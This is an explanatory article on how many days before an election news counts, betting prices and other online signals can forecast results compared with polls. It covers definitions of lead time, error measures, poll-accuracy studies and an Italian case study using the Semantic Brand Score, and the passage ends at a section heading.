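# How far before an election news and online signals can predict the result, compared with polls

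## What lead time means and how it is measured

Since the 1930s, election forecasters have relied mainly on opinion polls, especially vote-intention polls, which ask a sample of people how they would vote if the election took place now. More recently, researchers have tried to predict results from what people write, search for, look up and bet on, hoping to do so earlier than pollsters can, or just as early for less money. Whether they succeed depends on lead time, which is how many days before the vote a forecast becomes accurate.

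The newer methods use online signals. The simplest is to count how often each candidate's name appears in a week of news articles and treat the share of mentions as a share of the vote, so 450 mentions out of 1,000 become 45%. More elaborate measures, such as the Semantic Brand Score, also consider how varied the words near a name are and how the name connects other words. Social media posts, web searches and Wikipedia page views can be counted in a similar way. Betting prices instead imply a candidate's chance of winning. If a contract costs 58 cents and pays one dollar if the candidate wins, the implied chance is about 58%.

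A substitute for polls is attractive because polls cost money and are often unavailable. Each poll requires someone to find and question a fresh sample of people. In *Election Forecasting*, Jennings, Lewis-Beck and Wlezien assembled more than 26,000 polls from 338 elections in 44 countries, but still had no poll for around 90% of the last 200 days before the vote. FiftyPlusOne, an American company that collects polls and builds forecasts from them, expects that most of the 435 districts of the House of Representatives will never get a public poll. People have also become less willing to answer. In *Forecasting*, a long review of the field, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) list non-response among the errors that are a growing problem for polling. Some countries also ban the publication of polls just before a vote.

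Polls are still hard to beat. Petropoulos and colleagues cite work on more than 500 elections in 86 countries in which polls, after statistical adjustment, remained strong predictors. They also describe the 1936 American election, in which the magazine *Literary Digest* gathered nearly 2.5 million responses and predicted the wrong winner, while George Gallup predicted the right one from a small representative sample. Like the magazine's survey, online signals provide a lot of data from people who are not a cross-section of voters.

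### Nowcasts and forecasts

Most pollsters ask which party people would choose in an election tomorrow. *Take “voting intention” polls with a pinch of salt* (2026), an essay by the British pollster Lord Ashcroft, points out that a poll taken a few days before a real vote can soon be checked against the result, but one taken a year before describes an imaginary election with no count to check it against.

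A nowcast is an estimate of how people would vote today, while a forecast is an estimate of how they will vote on election day. The meteorologist Keith Browning coined the word "nowcasting" in 1981, according to the Royal Meteorological Society's *Nowcasting*, to mean a detailed description of the present weather plus the changes expected within a few hours. *Nowcasting Guidelines* (Schmid, Wang and Harou, 2019) uses a later definition with a six-hour limit. Economists borrowed the word because official figures for output and prices arrive late, so they have to estimate the present too. RePEc, an index of economics papers, lists a 2005 paper by Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small with "Nowcasting GDP and Inflation" in its title. *Now-casting and the real-time data-flow* (Giannone, Banbura and colleagues, 2013) explains the term as a contraction of "now" and "forecasting".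 Election nowcasting resembles the economists' problem more than the meteorologists', since nobody can observe today's vote directly.

Political scientists have used "nowcasting" more loosely, for predictions made a month or more before an election, which are forecasts under the strict definition. *Nowcasting V. polling* (Lewis-Beck, Nadeau and Bélanger, 2011) presented nowcasting as a new technique for British elections and listed a three-month lead among its advantages. *The British general election* (Lewis-Beck) gave "nowcasts" of the 2015 contest from six months to one month ahead.

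Current polls and a forecast of the election result can differ widely. In early October 2013 the Conservatives trailed by seven points in British polls, but Fisher (2013) forecast a healthy Conservative lead at the 2015 election and gave the party an 85% chance of finishing as the largest. The polls measured support at the time, while the forecast was for an election nineteen months later, which the Conservatives won. In US midterm elections, the president's party has usually lost ground between summer and November, so at the end of July 2026 FiftyPlusOne's polling model added 1.7 points to the Democratic margin. A five-point Democratic lead in the polls would become an expected lead of 6.7 points in November, give or take about 4.

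Publishers do not always distinguish estimates of the result if an election were held now from forecasts for election day. In 2016, the election-map site 270toWin showed FiveThirtyEight's "now-cast" next to two separate forecasts for 8 November. In October 2025, however, British newspapers reported that Reform UK was "on course for a record majority". *Is Reform UK on course for the ‘biggest landslide’ in history?* (2025), by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, traced the claim to an estimate of the result if an election had been held at that moment.

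A betting price is a forecast because the contract pays on the actual result. In Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren’t Likely to Replace Polling*, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien finds it "kind of funny" that people compare "a forecasting device with a preference-registering device". The comparison is still worth making, but it puts raw polls at a disadvantage because nobody has adjusted them for what usually happens between the poll and the vote. News counts measure current attention, and they become a forecast only when an analyst assumes some relation between attention and votes. For example, a scandal can increase a candidate's mentions while reducing the candidate's support.

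### Three things that go by the name of lead

A claim that a signal "leads by ten days" may mean that its error had fallen to an acceptable size ten days before the vote. This is lead time in the strict sense, and it depends on how much error the researcher chooses to accept. A forecast's date alone does not establish its lead time. Jennings and colleagues note that eleven teams of modellers forecast the 2016 American presidential election a median of 78 days ahead, with a range of 60 to 246, but those figures don't measure the forecasts' accuracy. The researcher must also choose between the first day a forecast meets the standard and the day from which it keeps meeting it. Jennings and colleagues require lasting accuracy, since an early success may be luck, and they use the day after which further polls bring no statistically clear improvement.

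"Leads by ten days" may instead mean that the forecast reached its stabilisation point ten days before the election, the day after which it no longer moves by more than a set amount. An analyst can find this point without knowing the result, so it is tempting to use, but it is easy to trust too much. The Princeton Election Consortium's *What constitutes a good poll?* (2016) reported that the group's aggregate of American state polls had stayed all year between 310 and 350 electoral votes for Hillary Clinton, with 270 needed to win. The group's *Sharpening the 2016 Presidential Forecast* (2016) took the stability of opinion into account in its prediction for November. Clinton finished with 227. The polls in several decisive states shared a large error, and an error that stays the same from week to week does not make the forecast move.

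Lead time can also mean how many days earlier a signal moves than the polls. To measure this, an analyst shifts either the signal or the polling series in time until their rises and falls match best. The calculation doesn't use the election date or result, so a signal could run ten days ahead of the polls all year and still be badly wrong about the result if the polls were wrong too.

A signal's lead over polls also depends on how the analyst builds the poll series, because poll averages include old interviews. FiftyPlusOne uses polls up to 90 days old and reduces their weight by about 3% a day early in the campaign and 14% a day in the last two weeks. A poll loses half its weight in about 23 days at the slower rate and in less than five at the faster rate. A signal that includes no old data will turn before the average does, even if the individual polls turned on the same day as the signal.

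### Which day a forecast belongs to

A poll's lead time depends on which date is used for the poll. If a pollster interviews people from 12 to 8 days before the election and publishes the results 5 days before it, the lead time is 10 days counted from the midpoint of fieldwork, 8 from the last day of interviews, and 5 from publication. All three dates are defensible. Jennings and colleagues use the midpoint where they can.

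Suppose a news signal uses articles up to day 5 and is published that evening. If it is matched with the poll by publication date, the signal can reflect three days of events that happened after the pollster's last interview. Even if it counts a whole week of articles, its midpoint is day 8, two days later than the poll's. Matching by the dates of the data shows which source contains the information earlier, while matching by publication date answers the more practical question of what a reader could have known on a given morning. Speed is a real advantage of online signals, and matching by publication date rightly credits them for it, but a study should not present faster delivery as foresight.

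Important news can break during this delay. FiftyPlusOne finished the calculations for its July 2026 nowcast just before *Politico* published new allegations against a Senate candidate in Maine, and had to open the article with a warning that the candidate might soon withdraw. Academic publication makes the delay longer. According to *How Accurate Were the Political Science Forecasts of the 2016 Presidential Election?* (Sabato's Crystal Ball, 2016), political scientists first published their forecasts on the Crystal Ball site, from late June onwards, and a journal then printed them in its October issue. Using the journal's date would understate their lead time by months.

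### How to measure the error

Write *f* for a party's forecast share, *v* for its actual share and *n* for the number of parties. The sign Σ means "add up over all parties". The three usual measures for vote shares are the mean absolute error (MAE), the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE):

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |f − v|

MAPE = (100/n) × Σ (|f − v| / v)

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (f − v)² ]

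MAE is the average miss in percentage points. MAPE divides each miss by the party's vote share, so a two-point miss counts as 5% for a party with 40% of the vote and as 40% for a party with 5%. RMSE squares the misses before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large misses count more. Misses of 3, 3 and 0 points have the same MAE as misses of 2, 2 and 2, but their RMSE is 2.45 instead of 2.

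The best forecast depends on which of these measures is used. Petropoulos and colleagues explain that a forecaster who is unsure of a number should report the median of the possibilities to minimise the expected absolute error, and the mean to minimise the expected squared error. Each part of their review has a different author. One recommends a diverse set of error measures, but the next warns that it usually makes no sense to judge a single-number forecast by several of them.

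RMSE has a second use, which can confuse readers who compare studies. Jennings and colleagues compute MAE from the raw polls, but they compute RMSE after fitting a line that relates past polls to past results. In one of their invented datasets, poll leads reliably shrink by half before the vote. The raw polls miss by 8.1 points on average, but a prediction that accounts for the shrinkage has an RMSE of only 1.7. In American presidential elections, the same polls give a lead time of 6 days by MAE on the raw polls and 48 days by RMSE after fitting.

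Forecasts that state a probability need the Brier score. With *p* for the stated probability of an event, and *o* equal to 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A score of zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The betting exchange Polymarket gave Donald Trump a 58% chance in 2024, as Undark reports, which scores (0.58 − 1)², or 0.18. On election day in 2016, The New York Times (2016) gave Clinton 85%, which scores 0.72. That is a poor score, but one miss does not prove that the probability was wrong, because events with a 15% chance do happen. Averages over many races are more informative, provided the races were in doubt. FiftyPlusOne reports a score of 0.029 for House seats in tests on past elections, but a low score is much easier to reach when so many seats are safe. Some authors, such as Petropoulos and colleagues, put a minus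 sign in front of the score, so that higher is better.

### An invented election

Party A wins 45% of the vote, Party B 40% and Party C 15%. The table shows estimates of these shares from an online signal and from polls, with the mean absolute error (MAE) of each estimate. Each estimate is dated by the day it describes.

| Days before the vote | Signal: A / B / C | Signal's MAE | Polls: A / B / C | Polls' MAE |
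|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 44 / 42 / 14 | 1.33 | 44 / 42 / 14 | 1.33 |
| 14 | 41 / 44 / 15 | 2.67 | 44 / 42 / 14 | 1.33 |
| 7 | 42 / 43 / 15 | 2.00 | 41 / 44 / 15 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 43 / 42 / 15 | 1.33 | 42 / 43 / 15 | 2.00 |

If the acceptable error is an MAE of 1.5 points, the signal first meets that standard 30 days before the vote, then misses it, and meets it again only on the last day. Its lead time is 30 days by the lenient measure, which counts from the first time it meets the standard, and 1 day by the strict measure, which requires it to keep meeting the standard until the vote. With an acceptable error of 2 points, the strict lead time is 7 days.

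If the stabilisation point allows movement of up to two percentage points, the signal is stable 14 days before the election, because no party's share moves by more than that from then on. On that day, the signal puts the wrong party in the lead, and its error is at its largest.

The polls repeat the signal's movements about 7 days later, so the signal's lead over the polls is about 7 days. When the signal turned against Party A on day 14, the polls had not yet moved and were closer to the result. The signal correctly predicted the polls' next movement, which took them further from the result.

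The same numbers can therefore support a lead of 30, 14, 7 or 1 days. Which forecast looks more accurate also depends on the error measure. The signal's 30-day and 1-day forecasts have the same MAE, but the 30-day forecast has the lower RMSE (1.41 against 1.63) and the 1-day forecast has the lower MAPE (3.1% against 4.6%), because the 30-day forecast is off by a point for the small party and the 1-day forecast gets it exactly right.

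### What a fair comparison with polls needs

The signal beat the polls on day 7 but lost to them on day 14, so an enthusiast or a sceptic could report only the day that suited their case. Petropoulos and colleagues warn more generally that people who propose a new method may choose the error measure, rival methods or test data that make it look better, and that journals worsen the problem by preferring positive results. Five conditions remove most of the opportunity for such selective choices.

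A signal should be compared with polls from the same date. Pollsters usually advertise the accuracy of their final poll, as YouGov does with its average miss of 0.9 points in South Australia in March 2026, and it would be unfair to compare a signal from a month before the vote with that figure. It is also unfair to compare a signal from the eve of the vote with polls that stopped ten days earlier. Estimating support on days without polls can also bias the comparison, though less visibly. Jennings and colleagues draw a straight line between one poll and the next, which is reasonable for studying how opinion moved. But if a party polls at 40% 30 days before the vote and at 44% 20 days before, the line gives 42% for day 25, and using that estimate gives the polls an unfair advantage because it depends on a poll taken five days later.

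Both should also be tested on the same outcome, either vote shares or the winner. A week after the 2016 election, Sabato's Crystal Ball put Clinton's share of the two-party vote at 50.5%. A forecast of 50.5% would have had no error on vote share, but most readers would have taken it to mean that Clinton would become president. Predicting the winner is also a much coarser test than predicting vote shares, since it is easy in a landslide and close to chance in a tight race.

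The same error measure has to apply to both, for the reasons that the tie between day 30 and day 1 shows.

Researchers should fix the lead time in advance. They run most studies of online signals after the result is known, when it is easy to find a day when the signal was right. In a two-candidate race, a signal that is pure chance, read independently on four dates, will match the winner on at least one of them 15 times out of 16, so a study that reports only its best day cannot rule out chance.

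Finally, the signal should beat a simple baseline. The natural one is "no change since the last poll", which predicts that the result will match the most recent poll published by the day of the forecast. This takes little effort, but such rules are harder to beat than they look. Petropoulos and colleagues cite a study of eight businesses in which 52% of the forecasts did no better than assuming that nothing would change. In the invented election, suppose that the poll describing day 7 is not published until day 4. A reader on day 7 then has the signal, with an error of 2.00 points, and the old poll from day 14, with an error of 1.33. The signal is more accurate than the poll describing day 7, but less accurate than the day 14 poll that readers already had.

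## How accurate polls are at each distance from the vote

Between 150 and 200 days before a national election, polls miss each party's share of the vote by close to four percentage points on average. At 50 days the average miss is about three points, and on the eve of the vote it is a little under two. Jennings and Wlezien calculated these figures in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space* from polls before 286 elections between 1942 and 2017. To improve on polls, an online signal has to be more accurate than this at the same distance from the vote. If its only advantage is lower cost, it has to be nearly as accurate.

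### The timeline method

The obvious way to study how polls approach a result is to follow them through one campaign. Wlezien, Jennings and Erikson, in *The “Timeline” Method of Studying Electoral Dynamics*, explain why this seldom works. Most days have no poll, and the random error that comes from questioning only a sample of voters is often larger than the real change in opinion between one poll and the next. The timeline method, which Wlezien and Erikson introduced in 2002, compares many elections at the same distance from the vote instead. It has four steps:

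1. Date each poll by the number of days from the middle of its fieldwork to the vote, and average any polls that fall on the same day.
2. Choose a day, such as 100 days before the vote. For every party in every election, write down its poll share on that day and the share it went on to win.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets of numbers are.
4. Do the same for day 99, day 98 and so on, to get a curve of polling error against time.

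The simplest measure for step 3 is the MAE of the raw polls. The alternative is the RMSE after fitting a line,

vote = a + b × poll

where *b* is the proportion of a poll lead that lasts until the vote, and *a* is a constant that can differ from party to party.

Wlezien and colleagues tried the method on elections in 45 countries and compared several ways of filling in the days without polls. Drawing a straight line between neighbouring polls left the average MAE over the last 200 days almost unchanged, at 3.6 points instead of 3.5. Adding random noise to the filled-in values, to reflect their uncertainty, raised it to 4.5. The shape of the curve hardly changed. Wlezien and colleagues accept that a real forecaster, who has no later polls, might have to carry the last poll forward instead.

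Correlations make early polls look more accurate than they are. Over the last 200 days, the fitted lines account for about 92% of the variation in vote shares, but much of this is because large parties tend to stay large. Wlezien and colleagues trace 86% of the variation in the polls to lasting differences between parties and countries, and only about 10% to changes over the 200 days. A count of news mentions that merely ranked big parties above small ones would also correlate well with the result, so the size of the error is a better measure of accuracy.

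### When later polls stop being clearly better

Jennings and colleagues applied the timeline method to their polls from 44 countries, from 1942 to 2014, to find out how early a forecaster can stop waiting for more polls.

Jennings and colleagues compare the polls' error on each earlier day with their error one day before the vote. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for each earlier day's error from 1,000 random resamples of the data. The optimal lead is the day from which the lower end of this interval stays at or below the error one day before the vote. Polls may still improve after that, but too little to distinguish from chance. Jennings and colleagues then repeat the search while allowing an extra half point of error, a full point, and so on.

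For American presidential elections from 1952 to 2012, allowing an extra half point of error increases the lead time from 6 to 14 days by mean absolute error (MAE) and from 48 to 86 days by root mean square error (RMSE). For all elections together, it increases from 6 to 27 days by MAE and from 16 to 104 days by RMSE. The table gives the lead times in days and the error on the last day in percentage points.

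| Elections | Measure | Error on the last day | Lead, no extra error | Lead, +0.5 points | Lead, +1.0 points | Lead, +1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential | MAE | 2.52 | 6 | 14 | 19 | 36 |
| US presidential | RMSE | 3.03 | 48 | 86 | over 200 | over 200 |
| All | MAE | 2.00 | 6 | 27 | 93 | over 200 |
| All | RMSE | 3.21 | 16 | 104 | over 200 | over 200 |
| All presidential | MAE | 3.12 | 10 | 18 | 57 | 92 |
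| All presidential | RMSE | 3.73 | 30 | 48 | 86 | over 200 |
| All legislative | MAE | 1.84 | 6 | 39 | 137 | over 200 |
| All legislative | RMSE | 3.10 | 19 | 139 | over 200 | over 200 |

(The article's conclusion gives 27 days for legislative elections with an extra half point by MAE. That is the figure for all elections, and the article's own table has 39.)

Jennings and colleagues found that polls lose, on average, less than a third of a percentage point of accuracy for each extra month before the vote. They had assumed a loss of one point per month. The loss is steeper near the vote. In Jennings and Wlezien's figures, polls are about a point less accurate 50 days before the vote than on its eve, and only about one more point less accurate 150 days before.

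### Presidential and legislative elections

With no extra error allowed, the MAE lead is 10 days for presidential elections and 6 for legislative ones, even though presidential elections are harder to forecast early. The presidential lead is longer because the rule compares polls with their own final error, which is much larger in presidential elections and so easier to match. Jennings and Wlezien put the average miss 200 days before the vote at 5.9 points for presidential elections and 3.3 for legislative ones. Polls more than six months before a legislative election are about as accurate as polls on the last day before a presidential one.

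The table also shows a longer lead for legislative elections once some extra error is allowed. With a full point of extra MAE, the lead is 137 days, against 57 for presidential elections. Jennings and colleagues suggest that this is because people vote for parties in legislative elections, and party attachments last, whereas voters may know little about a presidential candidate until the campaign is well under way. *The Timeline of Elections* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2016) had already used polls from 45 countries to study how political institutions affect the way preferences form.

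The evidence on different kinds of legislative election is less consistent. Allowing an extra half point of error, Jennings and colleagues find a lead time of 52 days in parliamentary systems and only 16 in presidential systems, as in elections to the US House of Representatives. Jennings and Wlezien find no real difference between the two. Both findings can be right, because polling error changes so slowly as the vote approaches that a gap of a few tenths of a point can move the lead time by weeks. A difference of ten or twenty days between two lead times therefore means little.

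### A check on five elections

Jennings and colleagues then checked their rule on five elections outside the data. They took the lead time for each election from that country's earlier elections, using the MAE with no extra error. For the two leading parties or candidates, they compared the poll average at that lead time with the average one day before the vote.

| Election | Lead in days | Error at that lead | Error one day before |
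|---|---|---|---|
| UK general election, 2015 | 13 | 3.50 | 3.34 |
| US presidential election, 2016 | 6 | 2.17 | 2.78 |
| US House elections, 2016 | 12 | 2.21 | 1.45 |
| French presidential election, first round, 2017 | 18 | 2.35 | 0.87 |
| UK general election, 2017 | 13 | 3.67 | 2.45 |

Waiting until the last day cut the error by 0.6 points on average, from 2.8 to 2.2. That is a reduction of more than a fifth, though Jennings and colleagues consider it small, and in France the reduction was more than three fifths. The comparison also understates the value of the newest polls, because the last-day figure is an average over seven days.

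All five leads are between 6 and 18 days, so the check is no evidence for the claim in the article's abstract that the best time to forecast is "two to three months before the election". The 2017 British election is evidence against it. Jennings and colleagues describe a surge of nearly twenty points for Labour in the polls during the campaign, and the polls were far from the result for most of the 200 days before the vote. Theresa May announced the election only 51 days ahead, so forecasters did not have a date for it two months before the vote.

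### Problems with the rule

An early forecast passes if its error is not clearly worse than the final one's. This is easier when there are few elections to go by, because the error is then measured less precisely. Suppose polls miss by 2.5 points on the last day and by 3.3 points a month earlier. If a large set of elections gives a standard error of 0.3, the lower end of the 95% interval for the earlier polls is 3.3 − 1.96 × 0.3, or about 2.7. This is above 2.5, so they fail. If a small set gives a standard error of 0.5, the lower end is about 2.3, and the earlier polls pass with the same 3.3-point error.

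The American presidential figures come from only 16 elections. They also count the two candidates' shares as separate observations, although one candidate's gain is mostly the other's loss. Jennings and colleagues acknowledge this but do not correct for it. A correction would probably widen the intervals, and so lengthen the leads, without making any poll more accurate. A stricter test would count early polls as nearly as good only if the upper end of the interval for their extra error were below the tolerance.

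The longer lead times by RMSE are also weaker evidence because Jennings and colleagues fit the line to the same elections on which they measure the error. A forecaster in 1980 could not have known how much poll leads would shrink on average between 1952 and 2012. The separate constant for each party adds more hindsight, since it depends partly on the party's later results. If a party appears in only one election, its constant makes the line pass exactly through its result, whatever the polls were. Without these constants, the American lead time falls from 48 days to 36.

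Forecasters can learn only from past elections, and what they learn doesn't always apply to the next one. In *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts*, Branstetter, Chian and colleagues (2024) corrected each pollster's figures by its average error in previous elections. For the 2020 presidential election, this cut the average error on the winning margin in swing states by about 1.8 points. The correction made little difference in 2012 and 2016, and it increased the error for the 2014 Senate elections by almost two points.

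The "two to three months" also depends on how much extra error a forecaster accepts. For American presidential elections, the lead based on RMSE is 48 days with no extra error and 86 days with an extra half point. For presidential elections in general, it is 30 days with no extra error, 48 with an extra half point and 86 with a full extra point. For legislative elections, Jennings and colleagues recommend four to five months, but the lead is only 19 days with no extra error.

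An extra half point of error cancels about a fifth of the improvement that last-day polls make over a simple guess, and a full point cancels more than a third. Guessing that each American party would get its average share for 1968–2012 would have given an RMSE of about 5.7 points, based on the results listed in *Electoral Forecasting Using a Novel Temporal Attenuation Model* (Topîrceanu, 2020). Polls on the last day have an RMSE of 3.0. An extra half point of error on each of two candidates can also add a full point of error to the margin between them, which is more than the 0.3 points by which Joe Biden won Arizona in 2020.

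The MAE figures are a better benchmark for online signals because they describe polls as published and don't depend on a fitted line. They suggest that raw polls are nearly as accurate as they will get one to two weeks before an American presidential election, and one to four weeks before elections in general. Even these periods may be too long, because the MAE intervals are also wide when there are few elections.

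### Why early polls swing when results are predictable

Early polls in American presidential campaigns can change greatly, even though political scientists can often predict the result months ahead. Gelman and King (1993), in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable When Votes Are so Predictable?*, asked how campaign events could move the polls so much yet have so little effect on the result.

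A later chapter by Gelman and King, in *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*, gives examples of polling errors. Michael Dukakis led the polls by 17 points at one stage in 1988 and lost by 8. In mid-July 1984, national polls missed the Democratic share by 5.3 points on average, while a model by the political scientist Steven Rosenstone, which used economic and political conditions but no polls of voting intention, missed by 0.3. In early September 1988, the polls missed by 2.8 points and Rosenstone's model by 0.2. Polls don't always get more accurate as the vote approaches. In 1992 they missed by 2.8 points in early September and by 5.4 in mid-October.

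Gelman and King tested possible explanations for swings in the polls, using 49 polls from the 1988 campaign with more than 67,000 responses. Sampling error was typically about 4 points, too little to explain swings of 10 or 20. Question wording strongly affected how many people said they were undecided (about 15% with one wording and 60% with another), but had little effect on the candidates' relative support. Gelman and King also considered whether supporters of a struggling candidate hid their preference by saying they were undecided. If so, the undecided share should have risen among Republicans when it fell among Democrats, but the two moved together.

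Gelman and King's own explanation is that voters develop "enlightened preferences" during the campaign. Early on, people answer pollsters based on whatever they happen to have heard. By election day they have learned enough about the candidates to choose according to their party, their ideology and the state of the economy. Forecasters can measure these things months earlier, so they can predict how people will vote before the voters know. Gelman and King say this explanation fits the evidence but that they cannot prove it. Johnston and Lachance, who call the 1993 article the "charter statement" of current thinking about campaigns, add that the information voters have early on is often partial or even wrong.

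Erikson and Wlezien reached a similar conclusion in *The Timeline of Presidential Elections* (2012), using nearly 2,000 national polls from 1952 to 2008. They argue that these lasting influences decide elections, but only because campaigns make voters aware of them. According to a summary of the book on Political Wire, polls from the start of an election year have almost no predictive power, but this changes by mid-April. Voting intentions then shift gradually, and single events such as debates rarely change them much. On the eve of the vote, the correlation between polls and results is 0.98.

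Gelman later came to doubt part of the 1993 explanation, after studying the 2012 campaign with Goel and colleagues. They interviewed the same people repeatedly and found that few switched sides even while the polls were moving (*The Mythical Swing Voter*, 2016). In an article on Good Authority, Gelman wrote that many of the apparent swings were "really just differential nonresponse", meaning that one side's supporters had become more willing to answer pollsters than the other's. Two polls on Hillary Clinton's race against Donald Trump illustrate the problem. Clinton's lead grew from 5 points to 12 in five days, but the Democrats' lead in party identification also grew by seven points, from 3 to 10. Party identification is unlikely to have changed that much in five days, so Democrats were probably just more willing to answer the second poll.

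The 1993 tests could easily have missed this because they covered poll respondents who said they were undecided and could not detect people who refused to take part. Nonresponse is still unlikely to explain everything. In 1988, George Bush's support rose and fell among Democrats, Republicans and independents at the same time, which would not happen if the only change were in how many people from each party answered.

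How far before an election polls can be useful depends on which explanation is right. If swings come from nonresponse, pollsters can remove much of them by weighting their samples by party, and good polls should become accurate earlier. If voters change their minds as they learn, even a perfect sample in the spring can still give the wrong answer for November. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) makes the related point that when preferences are shifting, even extremely accurate polls look biased when compared with the result.

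### Forecasts from the economy and past votes

Forecasting models based on the economy and past votes provide another benchmark for online signals. Jennings and colleagues list how far ahead teams of modellers forecast American presidential elections. The median lead was 67 days in 2004 (seven teams), 99 days in 2012 (thirteen teams) and 78 days in 2016. The earliest forecasts were made more than 270 days ahead in 2004 and almost 300 days ahead in 2012. For the British election of 2015, twelve teams had a median lead of two months, and a review of their work found that later forecasts were not really more accurate. In other countries, a lead of three to six months is common.

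The near-perfect predictions for 1984 and 1988 must have involved some luck, since Gelman and King describe such models as usually accurate to within "a few percentage points". That is about as accurate as polls in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, but the models' forecasts are available in the summer. A news-based signal that becomes accurate ten days before the vote therefore has to compete with both that week's polls and a forecast that readers have had for two months.

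### Whether polls have become less accurate

In 220 elections across 32 countries, Jennings and Wlezien find no increase in the error of polls from the last week of the campaign, even though they report that response rates have fallen from more than a third to about 9% in twenty years. The mean absolute error (MAE) was 2.1 points in the 1940s and 1950s, 2.1 in the 1960s and 1970s, and 2.0 from 2000 to 2017. In eleven countries with regular polls since 1977, the MAE fell by about 0.8 points over forty years. They credit pollsters with adapting, especially by weighting their samples to match the population.

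The average error of polls can understate their error for large parties, which are the ones competing for power. In legislative elections, polls in the last week miss by 2.3 points for parties with at least 20% of the vote and by 1.3 points for smaller ones. In the 16 countries where Jennings and Wlezien know the sample sizes, random sampling alone would produce an error of about 0.7 points, but the actual error is 1.8. Interviewing more people would not remove the difference. Their figures also do not account for laws that ban publishing polls before the vote, which may affect the comparison between countries.

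Judging early polls by a single date can be misleading, as the 2016 American campaign shows. Topîrceanu measured the error of the RealClearPolitics poll average at five times, adding up the errors for all candidates. The total was 6.7 points about 14 months before the vote, 2.8 in February 2016, nine months before the vote, 10.2 in July, 4.8 in October and 3.9 on election day. The average was therefore closer to the result in February than on election day, but nobody could have known that in February.

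The accuracy of polls a month before the vote also varies a lot from one election to the next. Branstetter and colleagues made retrospective forecasts of American elections, using only polls completed by the date of each forecast. Their model treats support for a party like an infection that spreads between voters. About 30 days before the vote, their average error on the margin in swing states was 2.2 points in 2004, 6.4 in 2008, 2.2 in 2012, 5.4 in 2016 and 4.3 in 2020. Errors on a margin are often about twice as large as errors on one candidate's share. The forecasts were more accurate when a sitting president was running, perhaps because voters already knew one of the candidates well, but with only five elections this could also be chance.

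In 2024, Joe Biden left the race 107 days before the vote, so Branstetter and colleagues discarded the earlier polls and used only those that matched Kamala Harris against Donald Trump. No poll-based forecast of that contest could have been made much more than three months ahead. FiveThirtyEight's final national average put Harris about one point ahead, but Trump won the popular vote by about one and a half. That error of two to three points on the margin was modest by historical standards, but it put the wrong candidate in front.

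## Forecasts from online news in four Italian votes

One to four weeks before most elections, raw polls are already nearly as accurate as they will get, so a news signal has to be accurate by then to compete with them. In *Forecasting election results by studying brand importance in online news*, Fronzetti Colladon (2020) reports that the Semantic Brand Score (SBS) forecast Italian votes best from articles published about a week ahead. Using about 35,000 articles, the study tested the score retrospectively on four votes: the first round and run-off of the 2016 election for mayor of Rome, the constitutional referendum of December 2016 and the general election of March 2018.

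### How the score works

The SBS comes from marketing, where it measures how important a brand is in a body of text. Fronzetti Colladon treats the names of candidates and party leaders as brands, along with the words "Yes" and "No" in the referendum. A more important name might win more votes because readers remember it better, or journalists might write more about whoever is ahead in the polls. The forecast could work in either case, and the study does not try to decide between them.

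The calculation has six steps:

1. Collect articles from Event Registry, a database fed by about 75,000 news feeds. The searches include general terms, such as "municipal election" together with "Rome", as well as names, so that the text covers the whole debate.
2. Keep the title and the first 30% of each article, since most web users read only the beginning. Fronzetti Colladon also tried the full text, which gave no better results.
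3. Remove punctuation and very common words, and cut the other words down to their stems.
4. Build a network in which each word is a point. Link two words if they occur within seven words of each other, and give the link a weight equal to the number of times this happens. Drop links that occur only once.
5. Measure the prevalence, diversity and connectivity of each name.
6. Standardise the three measures and add them up.

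Prevalence is how often the name occurs. Diversity is the number of different words linked to it, so a candidate who appears only in stories about one scandal scores low. Connectivity is how often the name lies on the shortest route through the network between two other words. The length of a link is 1 divided by its weight, so words that often occur together are close to each other. If articles seldom mention buses near corruption but often mention each of them near a candidate's name, the shortest route from "buses" to "corruption" runs through that name.

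Standardising puts the three measures on the same scale. With *P*, *D* and *C* for prevalence, diversity and connectivity,

SBS = (P − mean of P) / SD of P + (D − mean of D) / SD of D + (C − mean of C) / SD of C

where SD is the standard deviation, and the means and standard deviations cover all the relevant words in the text. The forecast is then a simple share:

forecast for a candidate = candidate's SBS / sum of all the candidates' SBS

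The division is hard to justify because a standardised score has no true zero. A score of zero means only that a name is as important as the average word, and a name below the average would get a negative share of the vote. Moving the zero also changes the other shares. Scores of 60 and 30 give the first candidate 67%, but adding 10 to both scores lowers that to 64%. Fronzetti Colladon tried other ways to combine the three measures, such as a geometric mean, but rejected them because they forecast the votes less well.

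### The run-off in Rome

The most accurate forecast was for the run-off of 19 June 2016, between Virginia Raggi of the Five Star Movement and Roberto Giachetti of the Democratic Party. Raggi's SBS was 59.64 and Giachetti's 29.95, so the forecast for Raggi was 59.64 / (59.64 + 29.95), or 66.57%. Raggi won 67.15% of the vote.

| Measure | Raggi | Giachetti | Raggi's forecast share | Error in points |
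|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 28.74 | 15.90 | 64.38% | 2.77 |
| Diversity | 14.87 | 10.30 | 59.09% | 8.06 |
| Connectivity | 16.03 | 3.76 | 80.99% | 13.84 |
| SBS | 59.64 | 29.95 | 66.57% | 0.58 |

The SBS was much more accurate than any of its three parts because their errors cancelled out. Prevalence and diversity underestimated Raggi's vote, and connectivity greatly overestimated it. The errors also cancelled out in the referendum, where the three parts gave "Yes" 45%, 49% and 31%, the SBS gave it 42.5%, and the result was 40.9%. The definitions of the three measures don't make their errors cancel out, so a forecaster could not count on this in the next election.

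The SBS was far more accurate than either the last polls or a projection from the first round. The polls gave Raggi 56.89%, more than 10 points too low, but they were at a great disadvantage because pollsters had asked about a hypothetical run-off about two weeks before the first round and about four weeks before the run-off. The first round, in which Raggi won 35.26% and Giachetti 24.91%, is a fairer comparison. Dividing the run-off vote in the same proportion gives Raggi 58.6%, which is still 8.5 points too low.

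However, the run-off provides only one forecast, because Fronzetti Colladon pooled all 1,422 articles from 6 to 18 June. Without weekly errors, we cannot tell when the signal became accurate. The forecast also uses news up to the day before the vote, so it does not show that news could predict the result a week ahead.

### The errors week by week
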